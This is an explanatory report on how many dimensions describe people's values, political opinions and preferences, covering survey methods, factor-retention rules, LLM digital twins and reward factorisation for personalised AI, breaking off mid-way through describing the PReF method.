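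One number may not capture these people's morality, even though they form a single cluster. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which raises their scores on all six foundations and makes the foundations look more closely connected. Schwartz's method corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores show the person's priorities, which matter most when values conflict.

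### Morality as cooperation

A rival theory starts from the premise that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It derives the list of moral domains from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The theory has seven such problems, each with its own kind of moral behaviour: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting others' property.

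*Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry and colleagues, 2019) built a questionnaire around these domains and compared it with the original moral foundations questionnaire. Across four studies, the answers supported the new questionnaire's seven factors but not the five foundations.

Zakharin and Bates also found seven factors, but their list differs from the cooperation theory's. Theirs has separate factors for purity and sanctity, while the cooperation theory has no purity domain and has separate domains for bravery and property. A factor can emerge only if the questionnaire includes questions about it, so each result is good evidence that its domains are distinct but much weaker evidence that its list is complete.

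### How much depends on the country?

If most differences in values lay between countries, developers could offer each country its own persona and serve most people well. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, measured the share for 243 questions from the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries had answered. They sorted questions into topics and averaged the results:

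| Topic | Share of variance between countries | Share within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 69% |
| Religion | 26% | 74% |
| Migration | 17% | 83% |
| Economic values | 13% | 87% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 91% |

No question varied more between countries than within them. Fifty-nine personas that each matched one country's average exactly would reproduce 31% of the differences in opinions about sexuality and 13% of the differences in economic values.

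Measurement error makes these shares look smaller than they are. When someone misreads a question, the error counts as a difference between that person and other people in their country. If half of the variance in answers about religion were measurement error, countries would account for 52% of the stable differences instead of 26%.

Scores that average several questions have less of this problem. The means and standard deviations that Atari and colleagues report imply that 10% of the variance in equality scores lies between countries, rising to 30% for purity. Correcting for the scales' reliability raises these shares to about 11% and 34%. The purity figure is less trustworthy because respondents in different countries seem to have used several of the purity questions differently. The researchers advise caution in comparing national averages.

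On some values, religion separates people better than nationality does. Dividing Atari and colleagues' respondents into Christians, Muslims and people with no religion accounted for 46% of the variance in purity, but only 7% to 9% in care, equality and proportionality. Three religious personas would capture more of the disagreement about purity than 19 national ones, but little of the disagreement about equality and proportionality, for example in an argument about pay.

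Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three surveys with about 169,000 respondents in total. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Values about autonomy, close relationships and competence ranked high everywhere. If a culture instils a value, they expected people to agree on it within countries and differ between them, but only conformity showed this pattern.

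### Evidence from choices

People may answer a questionnaire one way and act differently when they have something to lose. In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured 21 economic behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 US adults, with real money at stake in most tasks. Participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger, whether to pay to punish someone who had betrayed another player's trust, and how much a lottery ticket was worth to them.

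PCA reduced the 21 measures to six components, which explained 60% of the variance:

- **Generosity:** altruism, trust and returning favours.
- **Impulsivity:** willingness to punish others, along with some impatience.
- **Inequality aversion and caution in buying:** a dislike of unequal shares, combined with a reluctance to pay for lottery tickets.
- **Caution about lotteries already owned:** a willingness to give up a lottery ticket cheaply.
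- **Dislike of uncertainty:** avoidance of bets with unknown or complicated odds.
- **Overconfidence:** overrating one's own performance and knowledge.

If the 21 measures had been unrelated, six components would have explained 6/21, or 29%, of the variance. They explain 60%, so the measures share substantial structure. The remaining 40% can't simply be noise, because Chapman and colleagues took many of the measures twice and corrected the correlations for measurement error. The components don't explain 54% of the variance in altruism and 65% in patience.

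Attitudes to risk were less unified than standard economic theory predicts. The price at which people would sell a lottery ticket was nearly unrelated to the price they would pay for one, with a correlation of −0.11. A persona with a single setting for caution could therefore suit someone buying an investment but mislead the same person deciding whether to sell. Not every component needs a matching persona, though, because an overconfident person probably doesn't want an overconfident adviser.

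The largest dataset on moral choices comes from an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories and found three large clusters of countries, labeled western, eastern and southern. According to MIT News, players in the southern cluster were more inclined to spare the young over the old than players in the other clusters, especially the eastern one.

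The names "western" and "eastern" only loosely match the geography of the clusters. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* lists Kenya and South Africa in the western cluster, and some Middle Eastern countries with China and Japan in the eastern one. MIT News reports no marked differences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion among the 491,921 players who gave personal details.

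The researchers clustered countries by their average choices, so the clusters don't show that three personas could cover the players. Two players in the same country could still disagree about every accident. The players were also volunteers who had found the game online, so even the averages may not represent their countries.

### Do these systems measure the same axes?

| Instrument | Population | Dimensions | Variance explained among individuals |
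|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups | 2 axes, dividing into 4, 10 or 19 values | From under 5% to 22% for one axis, in European samples |
| Inglehart–Welzel map | National samples in the World Values Survey | 2 | About 40% in the worked example, against over 70% among countries |
| Revised moral foundations | 3,902 people in 19 countries | 6 | About 35%, estimated from loadings |
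| Morality as cooperation | Participants in four studies | 7 | Tested by model fit |
| Econographics | 1,000 US adults | 6 | 60%, after correction for measurement error |
| Moral Machine | Online players in 233 countries and territories | 3 clusters of countries | Clusters describe countries only |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems use different questions and treat noise differently. Their dimensions overlap, though, and some have different names because researchers draw the axes differently. On Schwartz's circle, researchers can draw an axis from openness to conservation, or turn it 45 degrees so that it runs from a focus on oneself to a focus on others. Either axis, with a second at right angles to it, describes the same two-dimensional space.

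The overlap is clearest in comparisons between countries. One of Schwartz's country-level dimensions runs from autonomy to embeddedness in a group. Across 37 countries, it correlates at 0.92 with measures of individualism from the World Values Survey and at 0.79 with Hofstede's, according to the online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism*. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argue that such measures, including self-expression values, all concern how important the individual is relative to the group.

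Among individuals, the case that these systems overlap rests more on the content of their questions. Schwartz's conservation values resemble the moral foundations of authority, loyalty and purity, since both sets of questions cover obedience and tradition. Self-transcendence resembles care and equality, and perhaps the generosity component in Econographics. Two contrasts therefore recur in several systems: tradition and the group versus individual freedom, and concern for others versus self-interest.

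Other dimensions appear in only one or two systems. Moral questionnaires leave out pleasure and ambition, so they can't measure how much someone values them. Schwartz's values have no close equivalent of proportionality or the willingness to punish. Personas that varied only on the two common themes would not distinguish between two traditional, compassionate people, even if one thought hard workers deserve more money and the other wanted everyone to earn the same.

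## Why do studies disagree about the number of dimensions?

The counts so far range from one to five dimensions for political opinions and from two to 19 for values. Populations differ, but much of this range comes from researchers' choices about which questions to ask, whom to ask, how to model the answers and when to stop adding dimensions.

### When to stop counting

Most rules for deciding how many PCA components to keep use *eigenvalues*. If every question contributes one unit of variance, a component's eigenvalue is the number of units it accounts for. In a ten-question survey, a component with an eigenvalue of 3.2 accounts for 32% of the variance.

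The table shows the first five eigenvalues from an invented survey. It also shows roughly what they would average if everyone answered at random.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 3.20 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Random answers, 300 people | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Random answers, 3,000 people | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The *Kaiser rule* keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single question. Here it keeps four components. The statistician Ian Jolliffe suggested a threshold of 0.7, which would keep five.

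The *scree test* keeps the components before a bend in the curve of eigenvalues. The curve drops by 1.7 after the first component, by 0.4 after the second and by no more than 0.25 after that. The sharpest bend is at the second component, so a strict version of the test keeps only the first. Someone judging by eye might keep two.

*Parallel analysis* accounts for sampling error, which alone can push eigenvalues above 1, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains. The analyst generates many sets of random answers, with as many people and questions as the real survey, and keeps components only while their eigenvalues exceed the random ones. With 300 people in the invented survey, this rule keeps two components. With 3,000 people and the same eigenvalues, it keeps four, because a larger sample makes it easier to tell a small dimension from chance.

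A fourth approach is to predict answers that were not used to fit the model, as Marble and Tyler did with political opinions. An extra dimension counts only if it improves the predictions. In simulations, a method of this kind from *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) slightly outperformed parallel analysis and other existing methods.

The rules disagree just as much on real data. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, analysed 518 sets of ratings of how well an AI system seemed to share the user's values. The Kaiser rule gave eight factors, parallel analysis six and the scree test two, and the researchers chose two. Parallel analysis can also give more factors than the Kaiser rule. On a very large dataset of software measurements, *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level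 Code Quality Metrics* (2026) reports 22 factors from parallel analysis and eight from the Kaiser rule.

### Finding two dimensions where there is one

*Risky Business* (van der Eijk and Rose, 2015) simulated 2,400 surveys to test how often the rules count too many dimensions. In every survey, a single dimension plus random error produced the answers, which were given on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With ten questions and a bell-shaped spread of opinion, the Kaiser rule found more than one dimension in 55% of the surveys and parallel analysis did so in 36%. With five questions, both figures were 2%.

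Studies disagree partly because some statements are much more popular than others. Suppose 100 people, ordered from left to right, respond to four left-wing statements. The 80 furthest to the left agree with two mild statements, and only the 20 furthest to the left agree with two radical ones. One dimension explains every answer. The two mild statements correlate at 1, as do the two radical ones, but a mild statement and a radical one correlate at only 0.25. The eigenvalues are 2.5 and 1.5, so the Kaiser rule finds two dimensions, though the second only separates popular statements from unpopular ones.

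Analysts can reduce this problem with *polychoric correlations*, which estimate how strongly the opinions behind the answer categories are related. In the ten-question surveys, they cut the error rate from 55% to 6% for the Kaiser rule and from 36% to 5% for parallel analysis. But a common statistical test that compares a one-factor model with a two-factor model still wrongly favoured two factors in at least 97% of the surveys under every condition.

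An automated version of the scree test never found too many dimensions, but other researchers report that it tends to find too few. Analysts also often ask whether a factor makes sense, but van der Eijk and Rose doubt that this helps, since researchers can interpret almost any pattern. They cite a demonstration in which factors from purely random data were easy to explain using the existing literature.

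The result also depends on who is in the sample. In the ten-question surveys, the Kaiser rule produced extra factors 63% of the time when opinion was lopsided, 11% when people were evenly spread and never when they formed two separate camps. The simulated populations also differed in how far apart people were, so the shape of the distribution may not be the only cause. Still, a polarised country could appear to have fewer dimensions of opinion than a moderate one even if a single dimension underlies both. A sample with many politically knowledgeable people may also appear to have fewer.

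### The choice of questions

A survey can miss a dimension that its questions leave out or barely touch. For example, a population's economic, social and environmental views might form three unrelated dimensions. Answers to two questions about the same area would correlate at 0.4, and answers to questions about different areas wouldn't correlate at all.

One researcher asks five economic questions and five social ones. The first two eigenvalues are both 2.6 and the rest are 0.6, so every rule above finds two dimensions in a reasonably large sample. Another researcher asks eight economic questions, one social and one environmental. The eigenvalues are 3.8, 1 and 1, and the rest are 0.6, so the rules find one dimension. When a survey has only one question about an area, there is no other question on that area for it to correlate with, so its dimension looks like noise. Neither researcher finds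 all three dimensions, and more answers to the same questions wouldn't help.

Researchers also drop questions after seeing the answers. Hegemann and colleagues started their factor analysis with 103 statements and dropped 88 of them, 32 because they were only weakly related to either factor and 56 because they didn't belong clearly to one. They then tested the remaining 15 on new participants, dropped two more and confirmed the two-factor structure. This is standard practice and produces a clear questionnaire, but the confirmation shows only that the chosen statements form two groups. It can't show that people judge an AI system's values in only two ways, because the statements that might have shown otherwise had already been dropped.

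A questionnaire's wording has some structure before anyone answers it. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that applies factor analysis to numerical representations of what the questions mean, without using any respondents. In its worked example, parallel analysis gave five factors, the Kaiser rule gave six, and another criterion gave two. If a questionnaire contains five groups of similar questions, finding five factors in people's answers is weak evidence that their values have five parts.

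### People who agree with everything

The tendency to agree with any statement can also add a false dimension. Suppose a survey has six statements about immigration, three in favour and three against. For each statement, 40% of the variance in answers comes from people's real views, 20% from their tendency to agree and 40% from noise.

1. Two statements on the same side correlate at 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, since both the real view and the tendency to agree push the answers in the same direction.
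2. Two statements on opposite sides correlate at −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, since the real view now pushes the answers apart.
3. The first two eigenvalues are 2.8 and 1.6, and the other four are 0.4. The Kaiser rule finds two dimensions.

The first dimension is the person's view of immigration. The second is how readily they agree, and it needs no persona.

If all six statements favoured immigration, every correlation would be 0.6 and there would be one dimension, with an eigenvalue of 4. The count would be right, but a third of what the six answers share would come from the tendency to agree. Subtracting each person's average answer, as Schwartz does, removes the false dimension from the balanced survey, but in the one-sided survey it would remove people's views on immigration as well as their tendency to agree.

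This tendency may also have influenced the two archetypes of Wedenborg and colleagues that differ mainly in how many values people identify with.

### When the middle position is a statement of its own

PCA assumes that agreement with a statement keeps rising or keeps falling as we move along a dimension. That works for "taxes should be much higher", but not for "taxes are about right", which people reject whether they want higher or lower taxes. Agreement with a statement like that depends on how close it is to the person's own position.

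Suppose five people have positions on a line from −2 (much higher taxes) to 2 (much lower taxes), and three statements have positions at −2, 0 and 2. Each person's agreement with a statement is 4 minus the distance between their positions.

| Position | "Much higher" | "About right" | "Much lower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

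The first and third statements correlate at −1, and the middle statement correlates with neither. PCA therefore needs two dimensions, which explain 67% and 33% of the variance. The first dimension runs from higher to lower taxes, and the second contrasts the centre with the extremes. But each person's position on the second follows entirely from their position on the first, so the five people form an arch on a two-dimensional map.

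Much of that map is empty. For example, nobody strongly agrees both that taxes should be much higher and that they are about right. A developer who treated both dimensions as real might build a persona with that combination of views. Methods that model distance directly can recover the single line. NOMINATE mostly avoids the problem because each vote is a choice between two outcomes, although a compromise that both extremes vote down could still cause it.

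### Large tables can look simple

A study may be right that a few dimensions describe people's preferences, even if those preferences don't have a few simple causes. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, studied large tables, such as millions of people's ratings of films. The *rank* of a table is the number of dimensions needed to reproduce it exactly. A table is *approximately low-rank* if far fewer dimensions can reproduce every entry to within a small error.

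They assumed that each person and each film has a list of hidden traits, perhaps thousands of them, and that a rating depends smoothly on both lists. They proved that the number of dimensions needed has an upper limit of roughly:

**constant × log(people + films) / error²**

Because of the logarithm, doubling the size of the table raises the limit by only a fixed number of dimensions. The first step of the proof is that a smooth function is approximately a sum of many simple terms, each a number for the person times a number for the film. This is the equation from the first section, but possibly with an astronomical number of dimensions. The second step uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a set of points can be moved into a space with far fewer dimensions while the distances between them barely change. The number of dimensions the new space needs depends on the number of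 points and the permitted error, regardless of how many dimensions there were at the start.

Udell and Townsend concluded that researchers should be wary of attributing low rank to, say, a handful of film genres, because low rank can arise however many genres there are. In *When big data actually are low-rank*, Budzinskiy (2024) showed that this claim is too broad, because although the theorem is correct, its "constant" can grow extremely quickly with the number of hidden traits. The claim does hold for some kinds of preference, including those that depend smoothly on the distance between a person and an option, as in ideal-point models.

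A "low" number of dimensions can still be in the tens of thousands. In Budzinskiy's simplest example, with an error of 0.1, the upper limit is 21,713 dimensions for a table with 100,000 rows and columns, and 38,291 for one with a billion, though real tables may need far fewer. The theorem can't explain why a 30-question survey has one or two main dimensions, since such a survey could never have more than 30. It is more relevant to huge records of people's choices, where a modest number of dimensions is poor evidence that people have equally few underlying tastes.

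### How many dimensions can rankings need?

Surveys also differ in whether people rate options or rank them. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, asked how many dimensions are enough to represent any possible set of rankings by distance, with each person ranking closer options higher. The answer depends on the number of people, *n*, and the number of options, *m*. If ties are allowed, and a tie means that two options are equally far away, then *d* dimensions are enough for every set of rankings exactly when:

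**d ≥ min(n, m − 1)**

For rankings without ties, the minimum number of dimensions lies between min(n − 1, m − 1) and min(n, m − 1), where n is the number of people and m is the number of options, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). These limits are equal when there are at least as many people as options, so for a large population the minimum is one less than the number of options.

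Suppose a city can spend a surplus on parks, schools or roads, and three residents rank the options:

| Resident | Ranking | Position on a map |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas | parks, schools, roads | (1, 0) |
| Kavya | schools, roads, parks | (4, 1) |
| Liam | roads, parks, schools | (1, 2) |

One dimension can't represent these rankings. On a line, one of the three options has to be between the other two, so it can't be the furthest from anyone, but each option is somebody's last choice. Two dimensions are enough. With parks at (0, 0), schools at (4, 0) and roads at (2, 3), Jonas is 1 unit from parks, 3 from schools and about 3.2 from roads, which matches his ranking. The other two residents' distances also match their rankings.

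Three options never need more than two dimensions, however complicated people's reasons are, so a study that offers only three options can't reveal a third dimension. With 50 options, a large enough population could need 49. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) shows that if people rank many options at random, a map with few dimensions almost always fails to represent all the rankings exactly. Real rankings are not random, so they may fit much better. Mathematics alone doesn't guarantee a good fit, so finding one is evidence of shared structure.

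### What a claim of "k dimensions" has to specify

A claim about the number of dimensions can guide a choice of personas only if it specifies the people, the questions, the rule for when to stop adding dimensions, and how much the extra dimensions help. Marble and Tyler's result for the US public does this, but "political opinion has one dimension" is too vague. The claim should also specify how the model relates people's positions to their answers. The tax example has one dimension if agreement depends on the distance between a person's position and the statement's, but two if agreement rises or falls in a straight line as the person's position changes.

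Prediction is the best stopping rule for personas, because a persona has to give advice that its user has not already approved. In Marble and Tyler's test, the model can use other people's answers to the same questions, but an AI persona will also have to give advice on topics that no survey covered. A test closer to that situation would hide every question on a topic, such as the care of elderly parents, and check whether positions estimated from the other topics predict people's answers to the hidden questions.

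## How much of one person's opinions do a few dimensions leave out?

A persona chosen by a user's position on a few dimensions will get some of that user's opinions wrong. Some of these mistakes don't matter, because the user would answer differently next month. Others concern firm opinions that don't follow from the user's other views. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a single survey, so they have to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

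### Ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) splits the differences in Americans' political answers into three parts. *Ideology* is the part that a person's position on a single left–right scale predicts. *Idiosyncrasy* is the part that this position doesn't predict but that stays the same from one interview to the next, and *instability* is the part that changes between interviews.

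They reanalysed the survey behind *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015), in which 1,137 US adults answered 13 policy questions in January 2014 and 513 of them answered the same questions again in late February. Each question had seven options running from left to right. The status quo was in the middle, with the typical Democratic and Republican positions on either side and more extreme policies beyond them.

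The model is the equation from the first section, with the residual split in two:

**answer = (left–right position × question's loading) + stable personal departure + change between interviews**

Suppose every question has the same loading and each answer has a total variance of 1. A person's answers to two different questions share only ideology, so they might correlate at 0.14 across the sample. Answers to the same question in January and February share both ideology and idiosyncrasy, so they might correlate at 0.56. Ideology then accounts for 0.14 of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42, and instability for the remaining 0.44.

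The real results were close to this. Averaged across issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (the figures exceed 100% because of rounding). Ideology therefore explained only about a quarter of the stable variation in people's opinions. Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share to 24% without changing instability, so idiosyncrasy must have fallen to about 32%, which is still more than half of the stable variation.

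A persona doesn't need to match the unstable part of someone's opinions, because if they give one answer in January and another in February, agreeing with either is partly luck. Leaving out their idiosyncratic opinions is a real loss, because they do hold those opinions, and the loss can grow when an AI system optimises hard for the dimensions it does track. Predictions based only on everyone's exact left–right position would correlate with their answers at √0.14, or 0.37. Using all their stable opinions would raise this to √0.56, or 0.75.

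The mix varied by issue. Opinions on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, were the most ideological, followed by opinions on taxes. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's other answers were almost no help in predicting them. A persona matched on left–right position would therefore be least accurate on some of the issues where people's opinions are most stable. Many people seemed to have no firm opinion on unions for a persona to match.

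Ideology explained 23% of the variation among the more politically knowledgeable half of the sample and 12% among the rest. Instability accounted for 38% and 51%, respectively. Among state legislators who answered some of the same questions, ideology explained 55%.

Offering seven options may have caused some of the instability. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged them into three (left of the status quo, the status quo, and right of it), ideology's share rose to 20% and instability's fell by the same amount. People were more certain about the direction of change they wanted than about how far it should go. Some people may also have changed their minds within six weeks, and two interviews aren't enough to distinguish that from noise. For less prominent issues, the researchers expect instability's share to be larger and all the other shares to be smaller.

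*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on repeated surveys in Britain, finds that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and, alongside ideological ones, significantly affect political choices such as how people vote.

### Why extra dimensions don't solve the problem

Adding dimensions may not capture these opinions, because a dimension has to link several questions in the same way for many people. Marble and Tyler give the example of a fiscal conservative who supports generous unemployment benefits. This person departs from the usual pattern on only one issue. Another conservative might depart from it on gun control, and a third on abortion. If these departures are unrelated, capturing them requires a separate dimension for each issue.

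Marble and Tyler's respondents answered each question only once, so the tests on hidden answers can't show how much of the unpredicted part of their answers was stable opinion.

### Two voters with the same score

Two invented voters, Mona and Nils, answer six questions on a seven-point scale like the one in Broockman's survey, from −3 (furthest left) to 3 (furthest right), with 0 for the status quo.

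| Issue | Mona | Nils |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | −2 | 2 |
| Health care | −3 | 2 |
| Immigration | 3 | −1 |
| Abortion | 2 | −2 |
| Gun control | −1 | 2 |
| Marijuana | 1 | −3 |

If the left–right score is a simple average, both voters score 0, even though they take opposite sides on all six issues and are 4 points apart on average. A centrist persona that answered 0 to everything would be 2 points off per question for each of them.

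Personas match people's opinions more closely when they have separate economic and social scores. Mona averages −2.5 on taxes and health care and 1.25 on the other four issues, while Nils averages 2 and −1. Personas with these scores would be only 1 point off on average. But both personas would still take the wrong side on gun control, where Mona is to the left of her other social views and Nils is to the right of his. If Mona and Nils gave the same answers six weeks later, these differences would count as idiosyncrasy.

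Broockman argues that political scientists often mistake middling scores like these for moderate policy views. Legislators look more extreme than citizens on such scores because they take the same side more consistently across issues. Broockman found that legislators' views on individual issues were about as moderate as citizens' views.

### How many people fit one axis?

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to separate people like Mona and Nils from true centrists. Their statistical model sorted 285,485 survey respondents into three groups by their answers to at least 20 policy questions each, which they treated as having two possible answers:

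- 72.8% fitted a position on the left–right axis.
- 20.7% had real opinions that didn't fit the axis.
- 6.5% answered as if at random.

A true centrist's mix of left-wing and right-wing answers follows a pattern. One survey asked whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. A centrist would reject both, giving a left-wing answer to the first question and a right-wing answer to the second. The people the model placed in the middle of the axis were the most likely to do so. They were also less likely than liberals or conservatives to take unpopular positions on questions the model hadn't used. Fowler and colleagues suggest that Broockman found so few moderates partly because inattentive respondents, who often pick extreme answers, were mixed in with them.

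Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *"Moderates"*, argue that the method counts far too many people as fitting the axis. The model lets people in the first group have any position along a line, but it gives everyone in the second group the same set of answer probabilities for each question, so Mona and Nils can't both belong to the second group. If that group's probabilities fit Mona's answers, the model has to put Nils somewhere else, usually near the middle of the line.

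The test used 15,000 simulated voters who answered 75 questions in 15 policy areas. A third of them had views in each area that were unrelated to their views in the others, a third had views that depended half on ideology, and a third had views that depended entirely on ideology.

| Simulated voters | Classified as fitting the axis | Classified as moderates on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated views in each area | 75% | 44% |
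| Half ideological | 88% | 24% |
| Purely ideological | 94% | 18% |

All three groups had the same share of moderate views on individual issues, yet the model classified more voters as moderate in the group with no ideology than in either of the others. A method that puts 75% of non-ideological voters on the axis can't establish that 73% of Americans belong there, though the simulation doesn't measure how many actually do. The minimum-wage result is still good evidence that some people with middling scores are true centrists.

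The 73% figure would be a poor guide to personas even if it were correct, because it is a share of people, not of opinions. Fowler and colleagues accept that someone can fit the axis better than the two alternatives and still hold unusual views on particular issues. Ideology accounts for about 25% of stable opinion, and that figure is closer to what a persona designer needs to know.

Voters seem to care about the difference. Broockman and Lauderdale cite a 2018 study by Douglas Ahler and Broockman in which only 30% of voters preferred candidates who matched their overall ideology over candidates who matched their mix of positions on issues. If people judge AI advisers the same way, most would prefer one that agreed with them on the issues over one that matched their overall ideology.

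### Can a language model predict the rest?

An opinion that doesn't follow from someone's ideology might still follow from their job, their family or their past. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a language model can learn from such details. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their lives and views. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and took it again two weeks later.

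In the revised version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each participant's answers to 150 of the survey's questions without seeing those answers. The last column of the table shows where each method's accuracy falls between 59.3%, the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer, and 79.5%, the rate at which people agreed with their own earlier answers.

| Information about the person | Correct answers | Relative to retest | Share of the gap closed |
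|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A demographic profile that included age, race, ideology and party was barely more useful than no information. An interview closed half the gap, and an interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of it. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did even better, at 75.2%. Much of what a broad label misses can therefore be predicted from details about the person.

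Collecting those details may not take long, since predictions based on a random fifth of each interview were still 67.1% accurate. But some of the predictions were easy. Participants had directly stated the answers to about a tenth of the questions in their interviews, and the survey covers facts, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work, as well as opinions.

### Why relative accuracy can mislead

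Studies of this kind often report *relative accuracy*, which is the model's accuracy divided by people's consistency on a retest. This accounts for people changing their answers, but it can make a model look better than it is. In Park and colleagues' data, predicting the most common answer for everyone already achieves a relative accuracy of 75%.

A score can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone supports a policy but mistakenly says they oppose it 10% of the time. If asked twice, they would give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always gave their real opinion would match 90% of their answers, so its relative accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%.

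The missing baseline mattered for Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building *digital twins*, models built to answer as a specific person would. The dataset covers 2,058 Americans and includes personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

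In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on the same people and their digital twins, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, with 1 for a perfect match. Twins given over 500 of the person's earlier answers scored 0.748. Twins given only demographics scored 0.746, the model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

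The extra information did help rank people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve when accuracy doesn't. If two people answer 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both is 1 point off each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also 1 point off each time, but it correctly ranks the second person higher.

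Park and colleagues' much better results may come partly from a newer model, although Peng and colleagues found no improvement with several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The questions also differed. Interviews about people's lives and views are closely related to the General Social Survey, while personality tests are little help in predicting whether someone would accept an algorithm in hiring. A persona that learned a user's politics might likewise be little help in predicting what that user wants from career advice.

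In five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, even predictions from interviews and survey answers were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. The model predicted that people would be more self-interested and calculating than they were.

Simulated people's answers also vary along fewer dimensions than real people's. The first component explained 14% of the variance in survey answers among Park and colleagues' participants, compared with 43% among simulations built from demographics and 24% among those built from interviews and survey answers. A developer who used simulated users to decide how many personas to offer would probably offer too few.

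## How many dimensions do people's preferences among AI answers have?

AI developers have a source of evidence about preferences that survey researchers lack. They can show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward function*, which scores answers, and then train or steer the model towards high-scoring answers.

Most developers fit one reward function to everyone's choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with this in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always giving the majority's answer disappoints the other 49% every time, while picking between the answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

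Training a separate reward function for each person would avoid this, but it could take over 500 comparisons per person. So several research groups have looked for a small set of functions that they can combine in different proportions for different people.

### Rewards as weighted sums

*Reward factorisation* gives every answer a score on each of several shared *base functions*. Each user has their own weights for combining the scores:

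**reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …**

Suppose there are two base functions, brevity and warmth, and two users, Olga and Pedro. Olga weights brevity at 1.5 and warmth at 0.25, while Pedro weights brevity at 0.5 and warmth at 1.

| | Brevity | Warmth | Olga's reward | Pedro's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

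**probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))**

Olga has a 73% chance of choosing A, and Pedro has an 18% chance. A single reward function with their average weights would score A at 2.625 and B at 2.875, so it would pick B for both of them and usually be wrong about Olga.

This is nearly the equation from the first section, where the weights are people's positions and the scores are loadings. But it has no separate term for the average, so the base functions also have to describe what everyone likes, such as accuracy. Six base functions might therefore represent one shared standard of quality and five dimensions on which people differ.

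### How PReF finds the functions

PReF is a method from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It has four steps:

1. **Make a table.** Each row is a user, each column is a pair of answers, and each entry records which answer the user preferred. Most entries can be missing.
2. **Factorise it.** A calculation closely related to PCA splits the table into a first guess at the users' weights and the answers' scores. A neural network then learns to produce the scores from the text, so that it can also score new answers.
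3. **Refine the guess.** The computer adjusts the weights and the network together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps this stable, because doubling every weight and halving every score would leave all the rewards unchanged.
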